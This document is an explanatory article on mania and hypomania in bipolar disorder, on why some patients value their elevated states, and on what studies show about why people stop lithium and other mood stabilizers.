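# Mania, hypomania and refusal of mood stabilizers: when good feeling is unwanted

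## What are mania and hypomania, and in what sense can a good feeling be unwanted?

Bipolar disorder is a psychiatric condition in which a person has episodes of abnormally raised mood and energy and, in most cases, episodes of depression. The elevated states are called mania when severe and hypomania when milder. In *Bipolar Disorders*, a chapter of the MSD Manual for clinicians, Coryell (2026) puts lifetime prevalence at about 2.5% in men and 2.3% in women, with onset usually in the teens, twenties or thirties.

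Treatment aims to end the current episode and then to prevent the next one. Few patients object to that aim when the episode is a depression, but some enjoy the elevated states, and some of those people refuse or stop the drugs that would prevent them. Clinicians still recommend the drugs, sometimes to a patient who has never felt better. The disagreement is partly medical, but it is also about what would justify treating a good feeling as a problem, which medicine alone cannot settle.

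### How the manuals define the two states

The two diagnostic manuals psychiatrists use are the American Psychiatric Association's DSM, whose current edition is DSM-5-TR (2022), and the World Health Organization's ICD, whose eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect in 2022.

For a manic episode, as Coryell sets out the DSM-5-TR criteria, a person must have an abnormally and persistently elevated, expansive or irritable mood together with increased activity or energy. This has to last a week, or any length of time if the person needs hospital care. The person must also have at least three of seven further symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable:

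- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep
- unusual talkativeness
- racing thoughts
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, or physical agitation
- heavy involvement in things likely to end painfully, such as buying sprees, foolish investments or sexual indiscretions

Finally, the episode must severely impair the person's functioning, include psychotic features (delusions or hallucinations), or lead to hospital admission. An episode caused by a drug or another illness does not count.

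Hypomania has the same list of symptoms as mania. They must last at least four days and the change must be noticeable to other people, but there must be no psychosis, need for hospital admission or marked impairment. An episode that meets these conditions is still hypomania even if it lasts well over a week.

Hypomania is, by definition, an elevated state that has not markedly damaged the person's work or social life, which makes it harder to justify treating than mania. A diagnosis of mania rests on features (a delusion, a hospital admission, a collapse at work) that give a clinician reason to intervene however the patient feels. A diagnosis of hypomania includes no such features. Coryell allows that mild manic states are sometimes adaptive, because they can bring high energy, creativity, confidence and exceptional social functioning. The reason to treat hypomania must therefore come from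 what the episode may turn into, what tends to follow it, or some judgement about the state that does not rest on visible harm.

The diagnostic boundaries are also less precise than the symptom lists suggest. ICD-11 requires "several" symptoms without giving a number, requires "several days" of hypomania where DSM-5-TR requires four, and does not require more symptoms when the mood is only irritable. Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler (2020), in *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*, measured the effect of such differences by applying ICD-11 and DSM-5 (the edition before the text revision) to the Zurich cohort, a sample of people from one Swiss canton whom researchers interviewed repeatedly between the ages of about 20 and 50. The estimates for mania were similar, at 5.4% of the population under ICD-11 and 4.7% under DSM-5, but those for hypomania were 9.9% and 2.2%. Episode length cannot explain the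 gap, since Angst and colleagues read "several days" as four or more. The more likely explanation is that DSM-5 requires an unequivocal change in functioning that others can observe. The numbers behind these percentages are small (48 people with hypomania under ICD-11 and 15 under DSM-5, out of 475), but only ten people counted as hypomanic under both manuals. Whether a period of unusually good mood counts as a psychiatric episode can therefore depend on which manual the doctor uses.

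Malhi, Bell and Bhui (2023) argue in *ICD-11 and bipolar II disorder* that ICD-11 separates hypomania from mania only by duration and severity, which implies that the two do not differ in kind. They also say that ICD-11 never clearly defines where hypomania ends and normal mood begins.

Impairment, which is supposed to distinguish mania from hypomania, is also a problematic criterion. Parker (2025), in *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*, cites an earlier study by the same research group in which 76% of people with bipolar I disorder and 86% of people with bipolar II reported that they functioned better during elevated states. Parker would prefer the criteria to require a "clear change in functioning", which allows for impairment without requiring it. The percentages are doubtful evidence of better functioning because they are based on self-reports,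 and Coryell observes that manic patients often lack insight into possible harm and tend to believe that they are in their best mental state. A person might also work brilliantly in the first week of an episode, be in hospital by the third, and report the first week truthfully. The figures do establish that the person having the episode and the clinician rating it will often disagree about impairment, on which the diagnosis depends.

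### Bipolar I, bipolar II and the states in between

One manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. Depression usually occurs too, but the diagnosis does not require it. Bipolar II disorder requires at least one hypomanic episode, at least one major depressive episode (two weeks or more of low mood or lost interest, with other symptoms), and no history of mania. An estimated 5% to 15% or so of people with bipolar II later develop bipolar I. Bipolar II is still a serious condition. Depression dominates its course and is usually why people see a doctor.

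Hypomania counts as part of an illness largely because of the other mood episodes a person has had. Malhi and colleagues point out that in ICD-11, hypomania does not warrant a mood disorder diagnosis if the person has never had any other kind of mood episode. Somebody who had two weeks of hypomania every spring, but never depression or mania, would not have bipolar II.

Euthymia is the settled mood between episodes, neither depressed nor elevated. Coryell describes these remissions as often complete, though many patients keep some residual symptoms. People can look back over their episodes most calmly in this state and decide what they think of them.

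In a mixed state, manic and depressive symptoms occur together. The US National Institute of Mental Health's guide *Bipolar Disorder* describes people who feel very sad, empty or hopeless while also feeling extremely energized. ICD-11 recognises a separate mixed episode, which the entry *Bipolar type I disorder* in the French medical catalogue CISMeF defines as a mixture, or very rapid alternation, of prominent manic and depressive symptoms on most days for at least two weeks. DSM-5-TR has no such episode, so a clinician using it diagnoses mania, hypomania or depression and adds "with mixed features" when at least three symptoms of the opposite kind are present. In its report *Bipolar Mixed States*, a task force from the International Society for Bipolar Disorders judged that definitions of these states were not well established, especially where depression is prominent.

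Mixed states show that mania and hypomania do not always feel good. The criteria for both allow a mood that is irritable and never euphoric, and in bipolar II, mixed hypomania seems to be more common than euphoric hypomania. The dispute over good feeling therefore concerns only some of these states, perhaps a minority.

### Why people take a drug while they feel well

A mood stabilizer is a drug taken long term to prevent manic and depressive episodes. Lithium is the best known. It was the first mood stabilizer that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for mania, according to *How Is Bipolar Disorder Treated?*, an older guide from the National Institute of Mental Health. Several others, such as valproate and lamotrigine, are also antiseizure drugs, and doctors now use some antipsychotics to prevent mood episodes.

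Doctors give lithium to treat a current episode and to prevent the next one. Coryell notes that it takes four to ten days to work on a current episode, so a patient with significant symptoms may also need a faster drug. The arguments are about preventive use. Coryell recommends maintenance treatment for all patients with bipolar I disorder once they reach remission, and people commonly continue it for years.

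As with any preventive drug, people take lithium between episodes to avoid a relapse, even though they may have no symptoms at the time. The benefit for a person in euthymia, if the drug works, is that future episodes do not happen, while any side effects happen now. For somebody who enjoyed hypomania, preventing episodes also means losing the good weeks. This can be especially awkward in bipolar II, where most treatment is aimed at depression. If the drug prevents both kinds of episode, the patient may lose the hypomania too, even though it was not the main reason for treatment.

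### Unwanted by whom, and when?

Calling a mood unwanted does not specify who does not want it or when. The word covers three situations, and the arguments for treatment are quite different in each. The people in the examples below are invented.

Ruth has been awake for most of five nights. Her thoughts come faster than she can follow, she is frightened, and she asks her doctor for anything that will slow them down. She does not want to be in this state. Elevated moods that begin well can end like this. Gruber quotes the psychologist Kay Jamison, who has bipolar disorder, in *Positive Emotion and Reward Disturbance in Mood Disorders*. "When you're high it's tremendous," Jamison writes, but later there are far too many ideas, confusion replaces clarity, and friends who had been laughing look afraid.

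Daniel had no such complaint at the time. In March he felt magnificent and put his sister's savings into a restaurant. By June his mood was back to normal, the money was gone, and he said he would have given anything to have been stopped. He wanted the state while he was in it and regretted it afterwards. The change can also go the other way, as when someone whose life on lithium is orderly but flat wishes they could feel as they did last spring.

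Amira sleeps four hours a night for six days, repaints her kitchen and signs three new clients. Her husband finds her exhausting and slightly alarming, and her psychiatrist wants to raise the dose. Amira likes how she feels, and a month later, back in her ordinary mood, she is still glad of that week, so the only objections come from other people.

Ruth's case raises little difficulty of principle, because she is asking for help and the doctor can give it. The typical dispute is more like Daniel's or Amira's, or a mix of the two, where the patient is content and the objection comes from relatives and clinicians, or from the patient at another time. The National Institute of Mental Health guide similarly describes a person with hypomania who feels very good and notices nothing wrong, while family and friends see the change. In the Zurich cohort, Angst and colleagues found that 12.5% of people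 who met the ICD-11 definition of hypomania had ever been treated for manic symptoms, while 56% had been treated for depressive ones. This is indirect evidence of what people want, because they can enter treatment under pressure from others and stay out of it for reasons unrelated to liking how they feel. Even so, the pattern would be strange if most people wanted to be rid of hypomania while they had it.

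Daniel's regret and the alarm of Amira's husband are not by themselves reasons for treatment. People regret marriages and degrees, and relatives disapprove of many harmless things. We need a further reason to give the objection more weight than the enjoyment, and there are five main candidates.

The simplest argument for treating a mood that the person enjoys appeals to consequences and holds that the episode, or the depression after it, will do damage that outweighs the pleasure. A bolder argument, from well-being, holds that the state is bad for the person, or at least less good than it feels, even while it lasts. A clinician may instead doubt the person's decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time, which has its own legal test. The argument from authenticity holds that the wish to stay high comes from the illness and does not really belong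 to the person. Finally, the person's own earlier wishes carry weight if they asked others, during a calm month, to step in.

Daniel's case gives some support to nearly all of these grounds, while Amira's gives much less. A ground that would justify treating her against her will might also justify interfering with many happy people who have no diagnosis.

### The connection with wireheading

Wireheading means producing pleasure or a reward signal directly, independently of anything the pleasure was supposed to track. The usual example is a person with an electrode in their brain who presses a button and feels delighted, regardless of what is happening around them.

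Most people who hear of the button think something has gone wrong with the life of whoever keeps pressing it, but the case is largely imaginary, so it is hard to know how much weight to give that reaction. People in euphoric elevated states are real and pose a similar puzzle, because they report intense pleasure and others still judge that something has gone wrong. There is also some evidence that their pleasure is partly independent of their circumstances. Summarising a programme of laboratory research, Gruber reports that positive emotion in people with bipolar disorder is stronger than in comparison groups and persists across situations, including neutral and negative ones. They also have trouble reducing the emotion spontaneously, although their ability to do so is intact. A hypothetical AI system assigned the goal of making people happy would have to decide whether this kind of pleasure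 counts towards its goal, and whether it could ever be right to take the pleasure away from somebody who wants to keep it.

The comparison is imperfect because the imagined electrode delivers only pleasure, while an elevated state also raises energy and activity and leads people to do things, some ruinous and some worthwhile. In Amira's case, for example, the kitchen was painted and the clients signed.

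## What do people value in their elevated states, and how many would keep them?

People with bipolar disorder say they like the energy, ease in company and feeling of being good at things that come with being high, as well as the pleasure. Amira's good week had the same mix. The fullest collection of these accounts is *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* (Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, meaning a survey of the research that follows a search plan set in advance. It covers 13 studies with 610 participants in total and groups what they valued into five themes.

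### What people say they like

The most obvious theme is enjoyment. Participants described their highs as pleasant, fantastic and gratifying, and one compared the feeling to the drug MDMA. Many also reported sharper senses, with more intense experiences of colour, music, touch and sex. A second theme, vitality, covers energy and enthusiasm. One participant would get too excited about a project to care about food or sleep. People also got on better with themselves and others. They felt confident, shrugged off criticism and found company easy. The theme of ability and achievement covers clear, effortless thinking and a great deal of finished work. Luksaite and colleagues treat creativity as a separate theme, partly because participants felt that it gave their lives a purpose beyond the illness.

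Enjoyment mainly concerns how the state feels, but the other themes include beliefs that could be false. A man may feel witty while boring his friends, and a colleague could check whether solutions that came easily were good. Most of the evidence is self-report and has the same weakness as patients' claims to function better when high.

Luksaite and colleagues searched five databases in March 2024, screened 819 titles and abstracts, and selected 44 articles to read in full. They excluded participants who reported nothing positive about elevated mood, so the review can show what people value in it but not how many people do. The search terms included words beginning with "creativ", and several of the studies recruited artists or other highly creative people, so creativity was almost certain to emerge as a theme. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because three Australian studies,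 all co-authored by Parker (the critic of ICD-11's criteria), supply 396 of the 610 participants.

A more serious limit is that few of the studies reported on bipolar I and bipolar II separately. People remembering a week of hypomania or a mania with delusions may both say they loved it, but the case for treating each state is quite different.

For *Bipolar Disorder is a Two-Edged Sword* (2012), Lobban, Taylor and colleagues interviewed ten people in the UK, six with bipolar I and four with bipolar II, about what they found good in the condition. Sam said that being high was like having a 100-watt bulb in your head instead of a 40-watt one. Alan described two "astonishing" years of comedy theatre that he thought he could never have managed without bipolar disorder. Participants mostly said that the condition improved talents they already had. Rebecca was good at any sport and better when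 high, but she said that no high would let her sing in tune. David even valued his psychotic belief that demons and witches controlled his thoughts, because most of his writing drew on it.

These ten people were not typical patients. Lobban and colleagues recruited mainly through user-led voluntary organisations, the information sheet was titled "Positive Aspects of Bipolar Disorder", and the interviewer told everyone at the outset that she had the diagnosis herself. All of this would attract people with good things to say and encourage them to speak up. But a clinic can bias answers the other way. Raphael explained that with clinicians "you're not really allowed to say that, cos that's bad insight", insight being the psychiatric term for recognising that one is ill. Patients who expect a doctor to treat their enthusiasm as a symptom will probably keep some of it to themselves.

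We also can't attribute the enthusiasm to people being high when they spoke. Lobban and colleagues excluded anyone who had met the criteria for a mood episode in the previous four weeks, and they discarded two of their twelve interviews because the participants were hypomanic. The remaining ten praised the state after it had ended, as Amira did a month later. Four of them described serious suicide attempts, so the group had not had an easy illness. The study still depends on memory, and Lobban and colleagues acknowledge that close friends might have experienced the same episodes very differently.

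Jamison, Gerner and colleagues had asked about the good side of the illness much earlier, in *Clouds and silver linings* (1980). They asked 35 patients with bipolar disorder and 26 with unipolar depression (depression without any elevated episodes) whether mood swings had made them different from most people in sensitivity, sexual enjoyment, productivity, creativity and social ease. Patients chose from four answers, ranging from "yes, definitely" to "definitely not". The bipolar patients also rated how these qualities changed during their elevated states and which changes mattered most to them.

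Bipolar patients strongly endorsed the benefits of their illness, while few unipolar patients saw theirs as beneficial. Men rated social ease as the most important change in hypomania. Women rated social ease, productivity and sexual intensity as equally important, and reported a larger rise in productivity than men did. With only 20 women and 15 men, these differences between the sexes are suggestive at best.

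Jamison and colleagues questioned patients who were euthymic or only mildly depressed, not in the middle of a high. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem than the patients' mood. Every quality on the list was desirable, and the critical blog post *Magic Buttons, Silver Linings, and Two-Edged Swords* (2012) notes that the researchers admitted their phrasing might have drawn out positive answers.

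Two of the Australian studies illustrate how much the question format can matter. In one, 82% of 219 patients reported being creative when manic or hypomanic. In the other, Parker and colleagues asked patients to describe any advantages of their disorder in their own words, and 14% of the bipolar group named creativity. The questions also differ in content, because a person can be creative in an elevated state without counting it as an advantage of the illness. Still, a gap this large suggests that direct questions bring out benefits that most people would not think to mention.

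### Would you press the button?

Asking people to list the advantages of their condition doesn't show whether they would keep it. The best-known version of that question comes from the British television presenter Stephen Fry, who asked other people with bipolar disorder in a 2006 BBC documentary whether they would press a button to take it away. According to Lobban and colleagues, nobody said yes. Addelman (2018), in *New study sheds light on Stephen Fry's portrayal of manic depression*, a University of Manchester press release, says only that most would not. The people Fry asked were largely celebrities and high achievers, whose lives had gone well by most standards.

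The questionnaires in Parker and colleagues' 2012 paper did not directly ask about a button, as *Magic Buttons, Silver Linings, and Two-Edged Swords* points out, although the phrase "magic button question" in the paper's title makes it easy to cite as an answer to Fry. Patients at a Sydney clinic described the best and worst aspects of having a mood disorder, and said whether they agreed that it "can have advantages". Of the bipolar patients, 62% reported advantages, compared with 22% of those with unipolar depression. But a person can agree that an illness has advantages and still want very much to be rid of it.

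The 62% is also a shaky estimate. Only 335 of 885 patients returned the questionnaires, and 92 of the 111 with bipolar disorder had bipolar II, so few had a history of full mania. Luksaite and colleagues report that current mood made no difference to whether a patient named advantages, but their statistics for this are odd. They give a test value of 2.7 and a probability of .97, but in a simple comparison of two groups, a value of 2.7 would give a probability of about .10, which would be weaker evidence that mood was irrelevant.

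A survey from 2008 did use the button. Lobban and colleagues cite it as covering 3,330 adults with bipolar disorder, 54% of whom said they would definitely press it. The other 46% includes people who would probably press it or were unsure, so it doesn't show how many wanted to keep the disorder. Some of the 3,330 may also not have been patients. Medical News Today's *Global survey illustrates complexities of living with bipolar disorder* (2008) describes a ten-country survey of 2,688 patients and 643 health professionals, 3,331 people in total. If this is the same survey, as the nearly identical totals suggest, about a fifth of the respondents were health professionals.

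The most informative study is by Siri Folstad and Warren Mansell, who surveyed 103 people online in research for the University of Manchester. All reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, though nobody verified it. Folstad and Mansell asked participants whether they would press a button that permanently removed the disorder, then asked about a button that would let them switch it on and off as they liked, and invited them to explain their answers.

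Addelman reports that 77 people would remove the disorder permanently and 26 would keep it. Luksaite and colleagues put the number who would remove it at 75. Either way, about three quarters would remove it, a very different result from Fry's. Those who would keep it tended to see it as part of their identity.

The answers on the reversible button are harder to interpret. Luksaite and colleagues describe 49 people as willing to remove the disorder "only if the effect was reversible", but 75 and 49 add up to more than 103, so some people must have accepted both buttons. Most likely, 49 people said yes to the reversible button when asked about it separately. If so, it was less popular than the permanent one, which seems strange because a choice one can undo is usually easier to make. Perhaps people who wanted to be finished with the illness did not want a button that could bring it back. Some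 may also have doubted that they could trust themselves with it, since a person who brought the illness back for a good week might not want to remove it again.

Ponticiello, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On being and having*, similarly asked 20 adults, three quarters of them with bipolar II, whether they would accept if the interviewer could take away their bipolar disorder with a magic wand. The group split evenly. One woman replied, "Please tell me you've got that magic wand?" Another thought that losing the disorder would mean losing part of her compassion. All participants had been out of hospital for at least six months and had steady work or study and stable housing. The researchers recruited largely through participants' own contacts, and two of the researchers were also participants.

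The share of people who would press the button to remove their bipolar disorder ranges from none or almost none of Fry's interviewees to half of Ponticiello's stable group and three quarters of the Manchester sample. Part of that variation probably reflects how well life was going for the people in each group. None of the samples was random, and people too ill to answer a survey might be keener than average to press. Lobban and colleagues also point out that studies that recruit through psychiatric services tend to miss people who meet the criteria for bipolar disorder but manage without those services. They may have less reason to press. The Manchester figure of about a quarter who would keep the disorder is a reasonable working estimate, but it comes from 103 volunteers.

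### Keeping the disorder and keeping the high

All these buttons remove the whole disorder, including the depressions, so they are a poor measure of how many people would keep their elevated states. Someone might love hypomania and still press the button because the depressions are unbearable. One of the people Ponticiello and colleagues interviewed called mania "a good drug" with "a really bad comedown", and a man who had written a great deal on very little sleep said he would give up the papers to have his health.

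People can also refuse to press the button for reasons that have little to do with feeling good. Some of Ponticiello and colleagues' participants wanted to keep the disorder because it had made them who they were, and one because he believed God had a reason for it. The study separates enduring or "true" benefits, such as empathy, resilience and self-knowledge, from temporary or "false" ones. Much of what people enjoy about hypomania, such as the extra output, the sociability and the reduced need for sleep, counts as temporary. One participant called hypomania great and wished everybody could experience it once, but added that it ends in depression and so cannot last. The study classes creativity as enduring, though most participants felt it flowed best when their mood was elevated.

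Some benefits come from the depressions. Alan, who had conducted the funerals of children and young adults, told Lobban and colleagues that he could enter into the parents' suffering because he had explored a darkness in himself. If he refused to give up the disorder, we could infer very little from that about what he thinks of being high.

Parker and colleagues' figures support the same distinction. Increased empathy was the advantage that bipolar patients named most often (18%), but 14% of unipolar patients also named it, and hypomania could not have caused it in them because they had never had an elevated episode. Creativity and productivity are more likely to be benefits of being high, because 14% of the bipolar group named creativity and 8% named productivity, compared with 1% and none of the unipolar group. These percentages are low given the condition's reputation for brilliance. However,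 patients volunteered these answers, and some who enjoyed hypomania might not have thought to describe the enjoyment as an advantage.

Based on the Manchester study, Luksaite and colleagues suggest that 25% to 30% of people with bipolar disorder may be ambivalent about mania. That is close to the share who would keep the disorder, and it probably understates ambivalence, because many who would give up the disorder may still miss their highs.

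Some sources address more directly whether people want the elevated state back, and their estimates are higher but less reliable. *Natsukashii*, a conference abstract by Gordillo Montaño, Boned Torres and colleagues (2022), reports that a "great majority" of the stable patients interviewed wanted to feel hypomanic again, but it does not give their number. The title is a Japanese word for happy nostalgia, which the team used because they found no Western psychiatric term for this longing. Thomas Richardson, who co-wrote the 2026 review, has described a relapse prevention group in which only one person out of ten wanted to stop mania. This is a clinician's anecdote about people who had signed up to prevent relapses, so it is weak evidence for any percentage, but it makes it more plausible that far more people want the highs than want the illness.

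Mansell makes a related claim in the press release, that patients who want to keep the disorder would happily have the high moods without it if they could find a way. To test this, researchers could offer a third button that removed the depressions and left the elevated states alone, and a fourth that left only the hypomania. None of these studies offered such a choice, so we cannot say what share of people would keep the states that treatment takes away.

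### Being high and being happy

People who enjoy being high do not always regard it as happiness. For *High and happy*, Russell and Moss (2013) interviewed four people with a bipolar diagnosis about how the two were related. The participants found it hard to distinguish them. They welcomed the excitement of being high, and one recalled a burst of energy and wanting to dance all the time. But they associated happiness with self-acceptance, peacefulness and a sense of community, whereas being high brought chaos and disrupted their relationships.

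This seems to conflict with the many people in the 2026 review who said that elevated states brought them closer to others. Both could be right, since a person may feel connected to everyone in the room during the same week that their marriage starts to fail. Jacobs interviewed six people about mania for a doctoral thesis and found a similar mixture, with themes ranging from a "preferred manic identity" to loss, helplessness and painful moral emotions. Ten people in two small studies are too few to establish how common such mixed feelings are, but they show that a person can want to be high without judging it a good way to live.

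In *"Pyrrhonism" as a therapeutic response to the allure of mania*, the philosopher Paul Lodge (2024) describes wanting to return to mania. He was diagnosed with bipolar I disorder in 1994, after several months of depression and then a manic episode. During the episode he had more thoughts, they came faster, and he kept seeing connections that other people seemed to ignore. He felt as if he were seeing more of reality than usual. He complains that the DSM's symptom list leaves out how much he seemed to be learning and how enjoyable it was. He understood his constant talking as a wish to share joyful knowledge, and his grandiosity as the natural attitude of someone who had received an original revelation.

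After the episode, he still believed that he had understood something profound, but he had little idea what it was. Part of him wanted to become manic again to find it. He stayed on mood stabilizers mainly because he feared that mania would leave him socially alienated again, and apart from one or two hypomanic periods, the episodes did not return. The medication did not relieve his longing. His life looked normal, but he missed the person who had known those things and did not feel quite at home in the world without them. Lodge suspects that this kind of longing leads some people to stop their medication.

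It ended at some point in the five years before he wrote, when he came to an outlook he calls Pyrrhonism, after a school of ancient Greek sceptics. He no longer believes that any of his ways of conceiving of reality captures it as it is in itself. On this view, the mania was an experience of finite thinking "flailing around in an infinite reality". It was always going to fail, and it had not been on the verge of an insight when it stopped. Its lesson was that reality outstrips his attempts to comprehend it, and he did not need to be manic again to know that. He does not feel the old exuberant joy, but he says he has found a tranquillity that is better.

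Lodge missed, at least in part, what he took to be knowledge. If he had wanted only the joy, a change in his philosophy should have made much less difference. He admits that his memories of 1994 are somewhat vague, and few patients are likely to find relief in ancient scepticism. But he wanted the elevated state back for some 25 years and took the medication that prevented it throughout, so missing the highs need not lead to stopping the drugs.

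## Do people stop lithium because they miss the highs?

When researchers have asked patients why they stop lithium, missing the highs has not been among the main reasons, though many studies of stopping did not include it as a possible answer. Some patients who long for their elevated states, as Lodge did, do stop lithium to get them back, and many psychiatrists expect such patients to do so.

Stopping lithium is common. Scott and Pope (2002), in *Nonadherence With Mood Stabilizers*, interviewed 98 people in the north of England who were taking lithium or a similar drug for bipolar disorder or recurrent depression. Almost half (46) had gone against medical advice about their medication in the previous two years. Researchers call this non-adherence, which can mean anything from forgetting tablets to deliberately refusing them. Scott and Pope also cite a study of more than 1,000 people prescribed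 lithium, in which patients took it continuously for a median of 76 days before first choosing to stop.

### Where the belief comes from

The idea that patients stop lithium because they miss their highs dates from the first years of its wide use. In 1971 the New York psychiatrists Phillip Polatin and Ronald Fieve published a short article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on patients who rejected preventive lithium. They described creative people who complained that the drug took away their drive, and patients who did not want to lose their elevated moods. Theodore Van Putten's 1975 paper *Why do patients with manic-depressive illness stop their lithium?* also listed the loss of enjoyable highs, along with depression and a feeling that life on the drug was flat. Both papers were based on clinical observation. They established that some patients give this reason, but the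 cases a doctor remembers are a poor guide to how many do.

Jamison, Gerner and Goodwin made the first systematic attempt to find out in 1979, a year before the *Clouds and silver linings* study, with a paper on patients' and physicians' attitudes to lithium. Missing the highs was not the top reason for not taking it. The most common reasons, as Manwani, Szilagyi and colleagues (2007) report in *Adherence to Pharmacotherapy in Bipolar Disorder Patients*, were feeling depressed, disliking the idea that medication controlled one's moods, and disliking having a long-term illness.

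### Patients and clinicians answer the same questions

The most direct test of the clinical belief came from the same team in the north of England. For *Do clinicians understand why individuals stop taking lithium?*, Pope and Scott (2003) gave a questionnaire on reasons for stopping medication to 72 patients on lithium and 41 clinicians involved in treating them. Of the patients, 33 had previously been non-adherent. The other 39 had not, so they rated reasons why they might consider stopping.

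The clinicians thought the most likely reasons were "missing highs" and that the patient "felt well, saw no need to take medication". The patients most often chose being bothered by the idea that medication controlled their moods, being bothered by the idea of a chronic illness, and feeling depressed. Jamison and colleagues had found the same three reasons 24 years earlier. The two questionnaires are worded so similarly that they are probably related, which may explain some of the agreement. But patients in both studies could have ranked the reasons differently and did not.

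Feeling depressed is almost the opposite of the motive clinicians had in mind, a wish for euphoria. A depressed person may stop taking lithium because it doesn't seem to be working, or because they no longer see the point of looking after themselves.

Pope and Scott describe a high level of agreement between adherent and non-adherent patients, but their statistic for it, Kendall's W, is 0.059 on a scale from 0 (raters' rankings have nothing in common) to 1 (rankings are identical). This value was statistically significant but reflects only a faint shared tendency. The value for patients and clinicians together was 0.019, which is indistinguishable from chance. The safest reading is that reasons vary widely from patient to patient and that clinicians are not good at guessing them.

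The sample is also biased against finding that people stop lithium because they miss the highs. The 72 patients appear to be the lithium users among Scott and Pope's original 98, and 20 of those 98 had unipolar depression, so they had no highs to miss. The researchers also used laboratory records to choose people who had had a blood test for drug levels within the past three months. Anyone who had stopped taking the tablets for good in order to become manic would not have been having these tests. We can conclude that missing the highs is not the leading reason among people still in treatment, the group most clinicians see and were presumably thinking of.

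One possible reason clinicians get this wrong is that they often next see the patient during a manic episode. Truedson, Vallianatou and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons for discontinuing and restarting lithium multiple times*, went through the London psychiatric records of 123 people who had stopped lithium at least three times. When these patients first went back on it, 53% did so because of a manic episode and 12% because of a depressive one, and nearly three quarters were in hospital. A doctor who sees a patient stop lithium and return elated might easily suppose that the patient stopped in order to feel elated, even though people who stopped because of a tremor, or because they were fed up with being ill, would come back manic too.

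It is still reasonable to ask patients whether they miss the highs. According to AJMC's *Human nature limits good medication adherence in bipolar patients, Jamison says*, Jamison advises clinicians to ask about the experience of highs and to acknowledge the euphoria without romanticizing it, so that patients feel taken seriously. An individual may well stop lithium for this reason even if most people do not, and Raphael's remark about "bad insight" suggests that such a person won't always volunteer it.

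### What the records of stopping contain

Medical records document when people actually stopped, though in the doctor's words, while questionnaires only record what people think might make them stop. The largest study of such records is *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder*, by Öhlund, Ott and colleagues (2018). They read case notes from Norrbotten, the northernmost region of Sweden, where 873 people with bipolar disorder or the related schizoaffective disorder took lithium between 1997 and 2013. Of these, 54% stopped at least once, intending to stop for good. Doctors recorded a reason, and often more than one, for 561 such episodes.

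Adverse effects were a reason for stopping lithium in 62% of the episodes, most often diarrhoea (13%) and tremor (11%). The drug's actual or perceived failure to work was a reason in 21%. Reasons that might relate to good feeling were much less common. The patient refused medication in 6.1% of episodes, felt well in 4.6%, and complained of emotional blunting, a weakening of ordinary feelings, in 5.5%.

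In many of these episodes doctors stopped the lithium, for instance because of failing kidneys, so the 334 episodes that patients initiated are more relevant here. Adverse effects were also a reason for 62% of those. Refusal (10.2%), emotional blunting (8.7%) and feeling well (7.8%) were more common reasons than among all episodes, but patients stopped because of diarrhoea almost twice as often as because they felt well.

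Öhlund and colleagues had no category for missing the highs, so we can't tell from their study how many patients stopped lithium for that reason. A patient who wanted hypomania back might have been recorded under refusal, feeling well, or a side effect that was real but otherwise bearable. They also acknowledge that doctors may record the problems they find most relevant and so understate patients' own concerns. Even so, years of diarrhoea are reason enough to stop a drug, and we don't need to look for a hidden reason.

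Truedson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Swedish study, found a different pattern in London records. Physical adverse effects accounted for only 20% to 26% of the first three stops, and reasons classed as psychiatric for 72% to 77%. These patients were a small and unusual group, 123 out of 2,888 whose records were eligible, and four fifths of them had bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder. The psychiatric category also included about half of all the stops, for which the researchers found no specific explanation in the notes but strongly suspected the illness or a lack of insight. They assumed this when, for example, a patient had stopped taking lithium or dropped out of contact. Feeling well accounted for 4% to 5% of the first three stops, much as in Sweden. Longing for mania could have caused many of the unexplained stops or almost none.

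Manwani and colleagues interviewed 115 people with bipolar disorder at a psychiatric hospital near Boston about every mood stabilizer they had ever taken, using a modified version of the 1979 interview by Jamison and colleagues. Half of the group also had a drug or alcohol problem. Of the 141 reasons participants gave for not taking a mood stabilizer, 23% concerned attitudes to the disorder, such as believing oneself cured, and 21% concerned side effects. Mood-related reasons made up about 15%, but this category combined depressive and manic symptoms, so the share connected with elevated states must be smaller. Participants with a drug or alcohol problem most often said they had not taken their medication because they were intoxicated or hungover, or did not want to mix it with the substance.

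Dislike of having one's moods controlled was prominent in the 1979 and 2003 studies, but it is not universal either. In an earlier study by the Boston group, all the patients had both bipolar disorder and a substance problem, and none gave it as a reason. The reasons patients give evidently depend on who they are and how researchers ask.

### Evidence from pharmacies and predictors

The best data on what people collect from pharmacies suggest that they don't stop drugs mainly to recover their highs. *Surprise Result for Adherence in Bipolar Disorder* (Evans, 2023) summarises a Finnish register study by Lintunen and colleagues of 33,131 people with bipolar disorder. Of these people, 59% did not collect at least one prescribed drug. Patients left only 11.3% of lithium uncollected, compared with at least 14% for the other mood stabilizers. If recovering the highs were the main motive, people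 should be especially keen to abandon lithium, because it has the strongest reputation for taking the highs away.

This evidence is only suggestive. Doctors may reserve lithium for patients they trust to take it and to turn up for blood tests, and people can collect tablets without taking them. A register also doesn't record people's reasons for stopping or continuing. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that people with bipolar disorder find lithium uniquely intolerable, whether because of its effect on their highs or for any other reason.

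Bartoli, Cavaleri and colleagues pooled 19 studies in *Clinical and Sociodemographic Correlates of Poor Medication Adherence* (2026) and found that poorly adherent patients had had more manic episodes than other patients, but not significantly more depressive ones. We would expect this if people who love mania avoid their drugs, but equally if avoiding the drugs for any reason leads to more mania. Poorly adherent patients also had markedly less insight and about three times the odds of having a substance use disorder. Bartoli and colleagues judge the evidence generally weak.

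Scott and Pope's comparison is more helpful because it concerns beliefs. They found that people who missed at least 30% of their tablets reported side effects about as severe as people who took them did. But those who missed tablets were more opposed to preventive treatment, more negative about medication in general and more inclined to deny that their illness was severe. People may miss some tablets for different reasons than they stop for good, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the Swedish emphasis on side effects. However, Scott and Pope's attitude questionnaire had no subscale for missing elevated states.

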